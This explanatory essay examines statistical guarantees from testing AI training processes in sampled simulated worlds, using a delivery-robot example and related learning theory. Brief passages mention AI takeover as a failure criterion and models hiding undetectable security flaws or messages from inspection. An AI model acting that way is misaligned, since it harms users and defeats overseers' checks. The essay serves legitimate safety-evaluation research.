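# Safety guarantees from sampled environments when the real-world distribution is unknown

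## What is the proposal, and why is the unknown distribution a problem?

Developers usually test an AI system after training it, by giving the finished model questions or tasks and recording how often it misbehaves. They could instead test the training process, the code and procedure that turn data into a trained AI. They would run the process from scratch in many simulated worlds, let each resulting AI act in the world that supplied its training data, and count the worlds where something goes wrong. If the worlds are drawn at random from a fixed probability distribution, standard statistics gives a bound, called a sampled-environment guarantee, on how often the process would fail in further worlds from that distribution. But people will use the AI in the real world, which no known procedure drew from that distribution, and it is an open question how far the bound applies there.

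Adam Kalai, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, put the proposal in this form in his talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (Kalai, 2025). It was one of twenty talks of five minutes each that *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) lists for a single day in April. Kalai had time for little more than an outline, and he skipped the details of the theorem.

The proposal is to test a program, which Kalai calls the alignment process and likens to DNA. People write the code, and running it produces a trained model that they hope is aligned, meaning that it does what they intend. The code may use any technique, from inspecting a model's internal workings to having other AIs help supervise it.

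The program runs inside an environment, a complete setting with its own synthetic training data, simulated actors and rules. The program might produce a language model in one environment and a chess player in another, and a third environment might be set on Mars. After the AI has acted in its environment for as long as the testers choose to simulate, a small second program applies the failure criterion, a rule the testers wrote in advance to classify each run as a success or a failure. The rule can concern anything the simulator tracks. Kalai mentions unfairness, an AI taking control, and someone using the AI to destroy everyone, and suggests that testers could also compare a world with the AI to one without it. The testers then draw another environment and repeat the process, training from scratch.

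Kalai also sees the simulator as a way to make written principles testable. AI companies publish documents on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, but reading a rule like "don't kill everyone" to a model doesn't show whether the model will follow it. In a simulated world, one can test this by counting how many people survive.

### Why the process, and why in simulation

Kalai's stated reason for testing the process instead of the model is that models are hard to evaluate, and a superintelligent one would be harder still. Another reason is that a finished model comes from one training run on one body of data. Testing it on more tasks only teaches testers more about that model, and much of the evidence no longer applies once the model is retrained. Testers can run the process 300 times. Each run shows what the code produces in a world its designers did not tune it for,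 and the real training run is a further run of the same code. Testers also get this evidence before the real model exists and can do any harm.

The AI's knowledge also differs. A model trained on real data and then placed in a simulated town is outside its training distribution, so it may behave differently there. An AI that the process trained inside the simulated town has data only from that town.

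*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) instead simulates the deployment of a finished language model. Developers can predict a rate of misbehaviour before release and later compare it with the rate users encounter. The forecast applies only to that model, but if it is wrong, use after release will soon show it. A bound on a process that will run only once in reality is harder to check this way, because one run gives only one outcome.

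Tests of the process can also miss a dangerous model. The failure rate is an average over runs, so a process that produces a dangerous model in one world out of 200 may well meet the target. Testers would have to examine the real model to find out whether it is dangerous. Process tests therefore look more like a supplement to model tests than a replacement, although the title of the talk suggests they are a replacement.

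Simulation is useful because some failures take decades to unfold and others would leave nobody to learn from them. Kalai observes that in a simulation one can "run things out". An earlier essay, *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, argues the point at more length. It compares powerful AI with nuclear weapons, which engineers now test in simulation, and proposes simulated worlds that end with a choice no experimenter could stage in reality. The winning agent must either revive and empower all the others at the cost of its own life, or keep permanent power at their expense.

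Unlike Kalai's proposal, the essay's proposal has a manager optimise the collection of worlds by pruning unproductive ones and branching productive ones. This is a reasonable way to search for good designs or for faults, but Kalai's bound depends on counting every world that the distribution produces. If testers discard worlds after seeing how they develop, and do not correct for the selection, their failure count no longer estimates the failure rate over the distribution.

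Simulating the consequences of a model's outputs might also expose harms that nobody could find by reading them. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, point out that a model can plant security flaws in long code, or hide messages in ordinary images, in ways that are provably undetectable by inspection alone. In a simulated world, someone may exploit the flaw, and the resulting damage can be measured. This is a demanding requirement, because it works only if the simulator contains an actor who knows of the flaw and a system worth attacking.

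### Where the idea comes from

Kalai said that he had loosely based the idea on a 2021 paper from his time at Microsoft Research, but he did not name it. Judging by content and date, the most likely source is *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (Garg, Kalai and colleagues, 2021). It models a learner that gets data from several domains, such as road signs from a few US states, and must do well in states it has never seen. The seen and unseen states are all drawn from one distribution over domains. Replacing each state with a whole world gives something close to the 2025 proposal. Kalai's page in the computer-science bibliography dblp, *Adam Tauman Kalai*, lists two other papers from that year on data that differ from the training data, both written with Varun Kanade. Neither title suggests a distribution over whole worlds.

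At the time of the talk there was no paper on the proposal itself, and none seems to have followed. The recent works that Kalai lists on his website deal with hallucination, fairness in chatbots and consensus sampling. Consensus sampling is a safety method with a proof behind it. An algorithm draws candidate outputs from several finished models, tends to release those to which enough of the models give similar probability, and otherwise abstains. This requires some of the models to be safe, but it doesn't require simulated worlds. Kalai still included simulation in the part of a tutorial that he taught in December 2025, where the slides list "probabilities, rewinding, simulation" as additional tools for overseeing future AI (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Alignment*).

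*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) is the closest formal treatment. It proves guarantees for a trained model over a distribution of requirements, but leaves open how to choose requirements that faithfully capture what people want.

### A delivery robot in 300 towns

Suppose a company has written a training process for delivery robots. Given a town's maps, traffic records and a few months of supervised driving, the process produces a controller for that town's robots. Before using it in one real town, the company writes a generator of simulated towns, which picks a street plan, a climate, a number of cyclists, the habits of dogs and children and so on, each with some probability. Together these probabilities define the environment distribution, D. The company also sets a failure criterion, under which a run fails if, within ten simulated years, a robot injures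 anyone or holds up an ambulance for more than a minute.

The company then draws 300 towns and runs the process from scratch in each. The draws are independent, so one has no influence on the next. Epsilon is the failure rate that the company wants to rule out, say 1 percent of towns. Delta is the chance that a process with a failure rate above epsilon passes the test by luck, say 5 percent. With these values, about 300 towns without a failure are enough, however complicated the generator is.

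Delta describes the test, and the company chooses it before drawing any town. It is not the probability that a process that passed is bad, which also depends on how common bad processes are among those that companies submit for testing. If nearly all submitted processes are bad, most of those that pass may be bad too.

Guarantees of this form already exist in robotics. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) bounds how well a robot's control policy will perform, on average, in new environments from D, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − delta over the draw of the example environments. That policy is learned from the sampled environments and then used unchanged in new ones. Under Kalai's proposal, the robot would get a new controller in every town, and only the code that produces the controller would stay the same.

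The support of D is the set of towns that the generator can produce. If nobody programmed snow, a snowbound town lies outside the support, and neither 300 clean runs nor 3 million would give any statistical evidence about it. Garg and colleagues similarly point out that nobody should expect an algorithm to recognise a yield sign if it has never seen one or anything like it. A town inside the support may still have a street plan that never came up in the test. The bound applies to that town as it does to any fresh draw from D, by limiting how often such draws go wrong.

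Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Cases are exchangeable if their joint probability stays the same when their order changes. If 301 towns are drawn from D and the process would fail in exactly one of them, the bad town is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance that the first 300 runs are clean and the 301st fails is 1 in 301. This would still hold if the generator picked one climate at random and gave it to all 301 towns, because the towns would be exchangeable, though not independent.

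The figure of 1 in 301 came from shuffling the 301st town in among the others. If the 301st town is the real one, there was no such shuffling, because the company knew which town it was before the test began and built the generator with that town in mind. The company therefore has no calculation that gives a figure for the real town.

### Fitting a distribution backwards

Kalai raised this difficulty in the talk and called it "kind of a funny problem". Testers care about the real world, so they have to "backfit" by looking for a distribution "from which the real world is a plausible sample". An opinion pollster samples at random from a population that already exists, and the random sampling justifies generalizing from the sample to that population. The designers in Kalai's proposal instead start with the one case of interest, the real world, and invent a population around it.

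A plausible sample is an environment that would not look out of place among draws from D. This condition is weaker than it may seem. Suppose the robots fail only at level crossings, where a road crosses a railway. The real town has a level crossing, as does one in 500 of the towns the company's generator produces. The real town still looks ordinary among the simulated ones, because nearly every town has some feature that rare. Over D, the process has a failure rate of 0.2 percent, well below epsilon, and a slightly better than even chance of getting through 300 towns without a failure. If it does, the company's conclusion about D will be correct, but the robots will still fail in the real town.

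A second company builds a generator for railway towns, with a crossing in six towns out of ten. It tests the same process and sees about 180 failures in 300 runs. The real town is a plausible sample from either generator, so we cannot tell from plausibility alone which failure rate applies, and the two rates differ by a factor of 300.

Kalai favors sampling from a distribution of simulations over building one simulation that matches the real town as accurately as possible. If that one simulation is wrong, he says, "you don't get any guarantees at all", whereas with a broad spectrum of simulations "maybe you'll catch problems". He compares using a broad spectrum to finding out whether something works for him by trying it on a bunch of humans, or even a bunch of animals.

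This argument is sound when the aim is to find faults. If a detailed model of the real town omits the level crossing, it will never reveal the fault, however often the company runs it. A generator that varies crossings, snow and ferries across many towns has some chance of revealing it. The argument is weaker when the aim is a guarantee, because a broad D gives no guarantee about the real town either unless there is a reason to treat that town as a draw from D. The comparison with animals has the same gap. If 300 mice tolerate a drug, a human patient's confidence depends on what biologists know about mice and people, and hardly at all on how the experimenter picked the mice.

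Widening D can also make the test less likely to include environments like the real one. D's coverage of the real environment is the probability it gives to environments similar enough to the real one to show the same failures. If coverage is one in 100, a test of 300 simulated towns will contain about three similar ones. If a wider generator lowers coverage to one in 10,000, the test will most likely contain none. More runs would help, but each run trains an AI from scratch, and Kalai concedes that the method is expensive and that simulators may be too strict or not complex enough.

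The example raises three separate questions. What can we conclude from 300 clean runs about further towns drawn from D? Does the result carry over to the real town, a step known as transfer? And can anyone build and defend a D for which transfer is reasonable? Answering one does not answer the others. The first company did its statistics correctly but was wrong about the town, and another company could have an excellent generator but too few runs. A company testing delivery robots can at least survey other real towns and count their level crossings. Kalai's proposal is meant for cases where the environment is the whole world, so there are no others to survey.

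## If the distribution is known, what do passed tests prove?

The theorem that Kalai skipped is probably close to a result that takes a few lines to derive. Suppose a training process fails in a share p of the environments in D, and testers draw n environments independently. The process gets through the first environment with probability 1 − p, through the first two with probability (1 − p)^2, and through all n with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is at least epsilon, that chance is at most (1 − epsilon)^n, which is never more than e^(−epsilon × n). The testers want it to be no larger than delta, so they need

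n ≥ ln(1/delta) / epsilon

where ln is the natural logarithm. With the robot company's epsilon of 0.01 and delta of 0.05, the logarithm is almost exactly 3, which gives the 300 clean towns. Statisticians use the same arithmetic as a rule of thumb: after n clean trials, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence.

The number of runs required depends only on delta and epsilon, the two numbers the testers chose. It is the same whether the process is ten lines of code or everything a large laboratory has written. Lowering epsilon can add far more runs than lowering delta. Cutting delta from 5 percent to 0.1 percent raises the number of runs from 300 to about 690, while cutting epsilon from 1 percent to one in a million raises it from 300 to about 3 million. A 1 percent failure rate may be acceptable for late ambulances, but hardly for an AI that might kill everyone.

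If one of the 300 towns goes wrong, the testers can still state a bound of about 1.6 percent, the failure rate at which a process would have only a 5 percent chance of one failure or none. A company that expects an occasional failure can instead plan to test 473 towns and allow one failure, which again rules out a rate of 1 percent.

The test often rejects good processes. A process that fails in 0.5 percent of towns comfortably meets the company's target, yet it has only a 22 percent chance of passing in all 300 towns. Even if the failure rate were 0.1 percent, the test would reject about a quarter of processes. Delta doesn't cover this risk, so the company has to calculate separately how often it will reject a good process.

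### What the 5 percent describes

The chance that a process that passed is bad can be far from delta. Suppose developers submit 1,000 processes, of which 900 fail in 1 percent of towns and 100 fail in 0.1 percent. About 44 of the 900 will pass, and about 74 of the 100. So 37 percent of the processes that pass have the higher failure rate, although a process with that rate has only a 5 percent chance of passing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua likewise warn that their own certificate gives no probability conditional on acceptance.

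To get a probability about the process itself, testers must start with a prior, which states how likely they thought each failure rate was before the test. If they considered all rates from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, then 300 clean runs leave a 4.9 percent probability that the rate exceeds 1 percent, and a 1 in 302 chance that the process fails in the next town. The 4.9 percent depends on the prior, though its closeness to delta can make the misreading look harmless. This prior implies that half of all processes fail in most towns, an odd assumption about code that engineers have worked on for years. A tester who thinks such code usually has either no fault or one rare fault would get a different answer from the same 300 runs.

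Even without a prior, we can say that a process has at most about a 1 in 800 chance of passing in 300 towns and then failing in the 301st, whatever its failure rate. A process likely to fail in the 301st town would almost certainly have failed in an earlier one. This is the chance of both events together, calculated before the test begins. It doesn't give the chance of failure for a process that has already passed in 300 towns.

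### Repairs and repeated tests

The derivation assumes that the developers fixed the process before anyone drew the towns. Otherwise, the factor 1 − p is wrong. Engineers who saw the 300 towns first could write code that recognises each map and loads a controller that works there. That code would pass every test but might fail in every other town D can produce. The engineers can study the generator as closely as they like, provided they don't know which towns will be drawn, because the bound holds for any process fixed in advance, including one tailored to the generator.

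In practice, a process will fail, and the engineers will repair it and try again. If they draw 300 new towns for each attempt, each test is valid on its own, but a team that keeps submitting bad versions has more chances to pass one by luck. After 14 such attempts, the chance that at least one bad version has passed is about 51 percent.

The remedy is to divide delta among the attempts. By the union bound, the chance that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. A team that allows itself ten repairs will test up to 11 versions, so it can test each at a delta of 0.05/11. This takes about 540 clean towns per version instead of 300, because the number of towns needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/delta. A team that doesn't want to fix the number of attempts can give the first attempt half of delta, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth and so on, since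 these shares never add up to more than delta. The tenth attempt then needs about 770 clean towns.

Changing the stopping rule during a test weakens the guarantee in a similar way. A company that sees one failure in 300 towns might decide to test another 173 and apply the rule for 473, which allows one failure. A process that fails in 1 percent of towns then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5 to 7.5 percent. If the company keeps going until it has seen 300 clean towns in a row, every process passes eventually, and one that fails in 1 percent of towns will need about 1,900 towns on average.

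Reusing the same towns after a repair is more dangerous, and the damage depends on how much the engineers learn from each test. Scientists often have this problem because they have only one data set and can't draw another. They set part of it aside as a holdout for checking their conclusions, and are then tempted to check repeatedly. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes that analysts should access the holdout only through an algorithm that limits what they learn from it. The proof relies on the fact that a short record can describe the whole exchange between analyst and holdout, which limits how many different conclusions the exchange could have produced.

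The same counting works for the towns. Suppose the testers report only whether a version passed, and stop at the first success. Until then the engineers hear only "fail", so they could have written down their 11 versions in advance, and about 540 towns are enough for all of them. If the testers also name one failed town after each attempt, the next repair can depend on that name. The number of possible versions then multiplies with each round, and the company needs about 9,500 towns for the same guarantee. If the engineers can watch complete recordings of the failures, the number of possible versions becomes too large for this counting to be useful.

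*The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a method that gives only yes-or-no answers, and notes that the number of bad hypotheses the earlier reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. Testers with a simulator have an easier option, because they can always generate more towns. Fresh batches for all 11 versions take at most about 5,900 runs, fewer than the 9,500 above, and the engineers can study every earlier failure in full detail. They can also stop testing a version at its first failure, which saves most of the runs on the worst versions.

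### Why domains count separately from examples

So far each environment has contributed a single result, success or failure. In most of machine learning, an environment supplies many data points, and one might hope that plenty of data from a few environments could replace data from many. Garg and colleagues give a simple model of this question. They start with a probability distribution over triples of an example, its correct label and the domain it comes from. To create a data set, they draw a triple at random, note its domain, and draw all the other examples from that domain. The learner gets several such data sets without being told their domains, and must produce one classifier with a low error rate on a random example from a random domain. Garg and colleagues call the distribution over domains a meta-distribution.

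Their first result reduces this problem to ordinary PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which a learner sees independent examples from one distribution and must, with probability at least 1 − delta, come within epsilon of the best achievable error. Examples from the same domain aren't independent draws from the whole distribution, since they share a domain. But the first example in each data set is an independent draw, because its domain wasn't fixed beforehand. Running any PAC learner on only these first examples therefore gives its usual guarantee for new domains as well.

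The proof is valid, but Garg and colleagues call it "somewhat dissatisfying" because extra examples from a domain bring no benefit. They therefore define a stricter kind of learner, which may need more examples in each data set as the target error shrinks, but not more data sets.

They show that such learning is possible when some features predict the label equally well in all domains and each of the remaining, unreliable features is only weakly related to the label in at least a tenth of domains. The algorithm keeps only features that correlate with the label in every data set. An unreliable feature passes this test in one data set with probability at most 0.9, and in all d data sets with probability at most 0.9^d, so the number of data sets needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of features. More examples per data set reduce the error further, but they don't help detect an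 unreliable feature that happens to predict the label in every sampled domain.

Garg and colleagues tried a version of this on web pages from computer science departments, separating students' pages from faculty pages. They trained on 711 pages from four universities and tested on 2,054 pages from 100 others. One of the strongest predictors of a student page was the number 19. At some universities, the researchers' source had downloaded the student pages at seven in the evening, so the file headers contained the hour, 19. The number worked well at those universities and badly elsewhere, so their method could discard it. The method generally beat the standard way of choosing words, but the theorem doesn't explain this success. With the experiment's 547 words, they would need about 90 universities, by the calculation above, to keep the risk of a surviving bad feature below 5 percent, and they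 trained on only four.

Longer simulations of the delivery robots therefore can't substitute for sampling more towns. If a company extended each run from ten simulated years to a thousand, it would learn a great deal about its 300 towns but would still have only 300 draws from D.

An average over domains can also hide serious failures in some of them. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) point out that an average error of 25 percent could come from a classifier that is perfect in three quarters of the domains and always wrong in the rest. They therefore set a threshold for acceptable error and measure the share of domains in which the classifier exceeds it. This measure is closer than an average to Kalai's count of failed environments.

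Two-level sampling is older than either paper. Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) describes an "environment" as a distribution over learning tasks, such as recognising one person's face or one written character. His learner studies several tasks and chooses a hypothesis space, a set of candidate solutions from which it will later pick one for each new task. The chosen set therefore restricts how the learner learns each new task, but the learning starts again each time. In this respect Baxter's model resembles Kalai's proposal more than the later models do, although it measures the best solution in the set rather than the one a learner would find.

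Baxter proves that both the number of tasks and the number of examples per task must be large enough, and that tasks with something in common need fewer examples each. For an accuracy of 0.1 and a delta of 0.05, his theorem requires about 130,000 tasks even in the simplest case. He also uses the average loss to limit the share of bad cases. If the average loss over tasks is 0.01, then at most a tenth of the tasks can have a loss of 0.1 or more.

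### Aligned-PAC learning

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua apply this two-level scheme to alignment. They hold that no single measure captures what people want from an AI. For example, a self-driving car trained to imitate human drivers may improve its average score by getting better at predicting ordinary trips on wide roads, even as it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. They therefore split what people want into many requirements, which they call proxies. Each requirement consists of a loss function that measures how badly the model does, a distribution of situations in which to measure it, and a threshold for acceptable loss. One requirement might concern imitation on ordinary roads, and another the probability of a collision in hazardous situations. Once the model meets the imitation threshold, imitating more accurately gives no further benefit, so it can't make up for collisions.

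The requirements come from a probability distribution, T, and the aim is a model that is unlikely to violate a requirement drawn from T. As in the earlier work, one first draws requirements from T, then draws situations, or examples, from each requirement's own distribution. Both kinds of draw use resources, and the theorems count them separately.

Suppose developers have trained a model on a known collection of requirements and want to know whether its success extends to the rest of T. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure the violation of a requirement by squaring the amount by which the loss exceeds its threshold. If the threshold is 0.05 and the true loss is 0.15, the violation is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. If the loss is below the threshold, the violation is zero. The misalignment gap is the average squared violation over T minus the average over the training requirements. When the gap is large,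 good training results are misleading because the model does much worse across T. A small gap isn't enough to show that the model is good, because a model that violates the training requirements as badly as the others also has a gap near zero.

Theorem 1 gives a simple way to estimate the gap to within epsilon. The testers draw about 8 ln(4/delta)/epsilon² new requirements from T, draw the same number from the training collection with replacement, and test the model on 1/epsilon fresh examples for each requirement. For an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of 0.05, this takes about 3,500 new requirements and 70,000 examples in all. The number of examples grows with the cube of 1/epsilon, so at an epsilon of 0.01 it reaches 70 million.

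The cube has to do with the noise in small samples. Suppose a model's true loss is exactly at the threshold, so its violation is zero. In a small sample, the measured loss will sometimes be above the threshold and sometimes below it. The results above count as violations, but those below count as zero and don't cancel them, so the estimate is too high on average. Testing more requirements the same way makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias, so the testers also need more examples for each requirement.

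Theorem 2 reduces the total to the order of 1/epsilon². The testers assess many requirements with one example each, then estimate how much the resulting score would change with two examples, four, eight and so on. They estimate each correction by comparing the score on a full sample with the average score on its two halves. The corrections vary less as the samples grow, so the testers need only a few of the corrections that use large samples.

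With the constants in the proof and a delta of 0.05, the method needs fewer examples than the simple method only when epsilon is below about 0.0015. At an epsilon of 0.1, it needs about 4 million examples, while the simple method needs 70,000. The constants may well be looser than necessary, but as it stands the theorem is mainly of interest for how the number of examples grows as epsilon shrinks.

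Theorem 3 proves that, in the worst case, any method needs at least on the order of 1/epsilon² examples and, separately, at least on the order of 1/epsilon² requirements. Even if the testers knew the model's exact score on every requirement drawn, they might still need that many requirements to estimate the average over T. The proof compares two distributions that differ only slightly in how often they produce a violated requirement. Telling them apart is like telling a fair coin from a slightly biased one, which takes many tosses however carefully one inspects each toss.

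### A test with a margin

Theorem 4 covers a test closer to the 300 clean towns. The testers accept the model only if its measured loss is within the threshold for every requirement they draw; they don't estimate the gap. They want to rule out a model whose true loss exceeds the threshold by more than a margin, gamma, on more than a share epsilon of T.

The derivation is the same as for whole environments, with one added step. A small sample may miss a violation, so the testers choose enough examples to notice it at least half the time. A standard inequality for averages shows that ln(2)/(2 × gamma²) examples are enough. If more than a share epsilon of the requirements have violations beyond the margin, each requirement drawn has at least an epsilon/2 chance of exposing one. The model then passes n requirements with probability at most e^(−n × epsilon/2), so 2 ln(1/delta)/epsilon requirements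 suffice.

With an epsilon of 0.01, a margin of 0.1 and a delta of 0.05, the test needs 600 requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples in all. The number of requirements is twice the 300 towns because the testers may overlook half of the violations. If requirements are hard to write and examples are easy to get, the testers can use about 316 requirements with 150 examples each, although the total rises to about 47,000 examples.

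The margin matters a lot when the acceptable loss is small. If a requirement allows a collision in 5 percent of hazardous situations, a margin of 0.1 means the certificate concerns only collision rates above 15 percent. A developer who wants a margin of 0.001 needs about 350,000 examples for each requirement, or 208 million in all.

The test also rejects many good models. Suppose every requirement allows a failure rate of 10 percent and the model fails only 5 percent of the time. With 35 examples per requirement, it will exceed the limit on about one requirement in ten by chance, and it has practically no chance of passing all 600. It would almost certainly pass with 400 examples per requirement, or 240,000 in total. As Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note, the theorem doesn't guarantee that good models pass. Keeping bad models out takes 21,000 examples, and a developer who also wants a good model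 to pass should expect to need several times more.

### Checking a model and finding one

All four theorems assume that the model was final before the testers drew any new requirements. If developers use the test results to choose or change a model, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua require either another independent evaluation or an analysis that accounts for the selection. The reasons are the same as for repaired training processes.

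It is much harder to say when a model that satisfies its training requirements will also satisfy unseen ones. The simplest approach is to apply the union bound to every model that training could produce, which works if the number of possible models is finite and modest. But a network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings. With that many, the union bound needs about a trillion training requirements to reach an epsilon of 0.01, compared with 600 requirements to check one finished network.

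Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a method that repeatedly trains models, shifting weight towards the requirements that earlier models violated, and then picks one of the resulting models at random for each use. They prove that this mixture meets all the training requirements in expectation, provided that some single model could meet every requirement by a margin and that each round of training comes close enough to the best possible result. The proof doesn't cover requirements outside the training collection, and they leave open in general how many requirements a learner must see.

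Dwork and colleagues had already answered a narrower version of this question, in which all domains share one measure of error and one threshold. Their learner picks the classifier with the smallest worst-case error over the sampled domains. The standard method, minimising average error, can go wrong here. It would choose a classifier with no errors in half the domains and 50 percent errors in the others over one with 30 percent errors everywhere, because the first has a lower average.

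Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of domains needed grows roughly in proportion to a quantity they call the domain shattering dimension, and that in general no method can succeed with many fewer. This dimension is the largest number of domains for which, for every way of dividing them into two groups, some available classifier does well on the first group and badly on the second. If the dimension is small, success in a few domains limits how badly a classifier can do elsewhere, but if it is large, a classifier can do well in every domain it has seen and fail in the others.

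This result establishes what the number depends on, but it hardly helps with a large neural network. The general limit that Dwork and colleagues give for their dimension rises with the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is, which is enormous for large networks. The true number could be far smaller if real domains have much in common, but someone would have to show that they do. Testing a finished process avoids this problem because testers don't need to know why the process works. Engineers can develop it by any method and on any number of practice environments, as long as the final test uses new ones.

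### Requirements are not environments

Although the formulas look alike, these works sample different things.

| Work | Drawn at random | Same in every draw | What the result limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai | whole environments | the training process | share of environments in which a run fails |
| Garg and colleagues | domains with data | one classifier | average error over domains |
| Dwork and colleagues | domains with data | one classifier | share of domains with too much error |
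| Baxter | learning tasks | a set of candidate solutions | average loss of the best candidate for each task |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | requirements | one finished model | share of requirements violated beyond a margin |

A requirement tests an existing model, whereas each environment in Kalai's proposal produces a new model. If the robot company's controller for one town meets 600 requirements, the company has evidence about that controller but not about what its code would produce from another town's data. If the code succeeds in 300 simulated towns, the company has tested 300 controllers, none of which it will use in the real town. The theorems of Aligned-PAC learning therefore give no guarantee for Kalai's proposal as they stand, and they depend on T as heavily as his proposal depends on D.

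Theorem 4 would still apply, since its proof doesn't require the thing under test to be a model. Each town would be a requirement, and each training run in that town, with new random starting values, would be an example. Suppose the company accepts a failure in 5 percent of the runs in any one town and trains 35 times in each of 600 towns. If every town passed, it could conclude that at most 1 percent of towns have a failure rate above 15 percent. If it instead trained once in each of 300 towns without a failure, it could conclude only that at most one town in 15 is that bad, using Baxter's step from an average to a limit on bad cases. But the stronger conclusion takes 21,000 training runs. Unless the company is willing to tolerate some failures in each town, it would do better to train once in each of 21,000 towns. If none of those runs failed, it could conclude with the same confidence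 that the failure rate over D is below 0.015 percent and that at most one town in 1,000 has a failure rate above 15 percent.

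## What must hold for the result to apply to the real world?

The company's bound applies only to new towns drawn from D, no matter how many simulated towns it tests. To conclude anything about the real town, the company needs an assumption that connects that town to D. It could assume that the real town is exchangeable with the tested ones, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, that the real town is drawn from another distribution similar to D, or that the real town is fixed and D produces similar towns often enough. Each assumption gives a bound with a short proof, but each can be wrong.

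### The real town as the 301st case

Suppose the 300 simulated towns and the real one are exchangeable. If exactly one of the 301 fails, it is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that the real town is the only one to fail is at most 1 in 301. For n tests,

P(all n tests pass and the real case fails) ≤ 1/(n + 1)

This is weaker than the 1 in 800 for independent draws, because exchangeable cases may depend on one another. But the proof requires only that the results be symmetric, so the real town may contain far more detail than any simulated one, as long as the extra detail doesn't affect whether the process fails.

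Statisticians use the same argument in conformal prediction, a family of methods that use a model's past errors to compute a range that should contain the next true value with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. For example, a proof in *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) relies on the fact that, when cases are exchangeable, the error in a new case is equally likely to take any rank among the errors in all the cases.

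This is again the chance that all 300 tests pass and the robots also fail in the real town. Once all the tests have passed, the chance of failure in the real town can be anything up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of 301 towns is bad, the towns are shuffled, and the last one is the real town. With probability 300/301, the bad town turns up during testing. With probability 1/301, it comes last, so all the tests pass and the robots are certain to fail in the real town.

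To limit the chance of failure after a clean test, we have to divide by the chance of a clean test:

P(the real case fails, given that all n pass) ≤ 1/((n + 1) × P(all n pass))

A clean test is most reassuring to a company that had good reason to expect one. If a clean test had a 50 percent chance beforehand, the chance of a failure afterwards is at most 2 in 301, or 0.7 percent. If it had only a 1 percent chance, the limit rises to 33 percent, and if it had a chance of 1 in 301 or less, there is no limit.

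The weak point is the assumption of exchangeability, and whether anything could justify it without a real shuffle is a separate question. However, a small departure from exchangeability weakens the guarantee only by a limited amount. We can measure the departure with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

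Suppose we swap the real town with one of the simulated towns. The distance for that swap is how much it changes the joint distribution of the 301 results, and under exchangeability it is zero. If it isn't zero, the symmetry argument still works with an allowance for each swap, and the bound becomes at most 1/(n + 1) plus the average distance over all the swaps. With an average distance of 0.02, the chance that all 300 tests pass and the real town fails is at most 2.3 percent, instead of 0.3 percent.

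*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a bound of this kind in which the cases most unlike the new case can be given less weight. Suppose 30 of the company's 300 towns come from a generator modelled on the real town's region and the other 270 from a generic one. The company could decide in advance to count only the 30. Its bound would start from 1/31 instead of 1/301, but the company would add only the distance for the regional towns, which may be much smaller.

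### The real town as a draw from another distribution

Now suppose the real town comes from a distribution Q that differs from D. For delivery robots, Q could describe the towns in which the company will sell them. For a process meant for the whole world, Q can only describe someone's uncertainty about what the world is like. If the failure rate over D is at most epsilon, then

failure rate over Q ≤ epsilon + total variation distance between D and Q

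The proof takes one step, because failure is an event and, by definition, the probability of any event differs between the two distributions by at most the distance between them.

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) proves a similar bound for classifiers, such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and used by someone else. Its bound has an additional term for inputs whose correct label differs between the two domains. With towns, this term would cover errors in the simulator's physics, such as when robots skid in a real town but not in a simulated one with the same description. The formula above leaves this term out, so it assumes that a town's description includes everything that affects the result.

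A different bound is often better for rare failures. Suppose Q never gives any set of towns more than B times the probability that D gives it. This applies to the set of towns where the process fails, so

failure rate over Q ≤ B × epsilon

For example, it may snow in 20 percent of simulated towns but in 40 percent of real ones, with no other difference between the two distributions. The total variation distance is 0.2, so a failure rate of 1 percent over D guarantees only a rate of at most 21 percent over Q. But B is 2, so the second bound guarantees a rate of at most 2 percent. To guarantee at most 1 percent over Q, the company needs about 600 clean towns instead of 300.

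B can also be large. If the two generators described earlier differ only in how often they produce level crossings, B is 300, and the failure rate of a process that fails at every crossing does rise 300-fold.

### Why detail makes these bounds useless

Suppose a town's description includes 1,000 independent yes-or-no details, such as whether the bakery opens on Sundays. Each detail is true with 50 percent probability under D and 60 percent under Q. This is a decent simulator, but someone who counts the true details and guesses that the town came from Q whenever there are more than 550 will be wrong less than once in 1,000 towns, so the two distributions are almost as far apart as they can be.

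*Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) proves that the distance in such cases is at least 1 − e^(−rho/2), where rho is the sum of a measure of the difference in each detail. Each detail here contributes about 0.01, so rho is about 10 and the distance is above 0.99. The company's bound on the failure rate over Q is then 1 percent plus more than 99 percent, which doesn't exclude any possible failure rate.

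The second bound is even weaker here, because a town in which all 1,000 details are true is about 10^79 times as probable under Q as under D. To keep B at 10 or below, Q could raise the probability of each detail from 50 percent to no more than about 50.1 percent.

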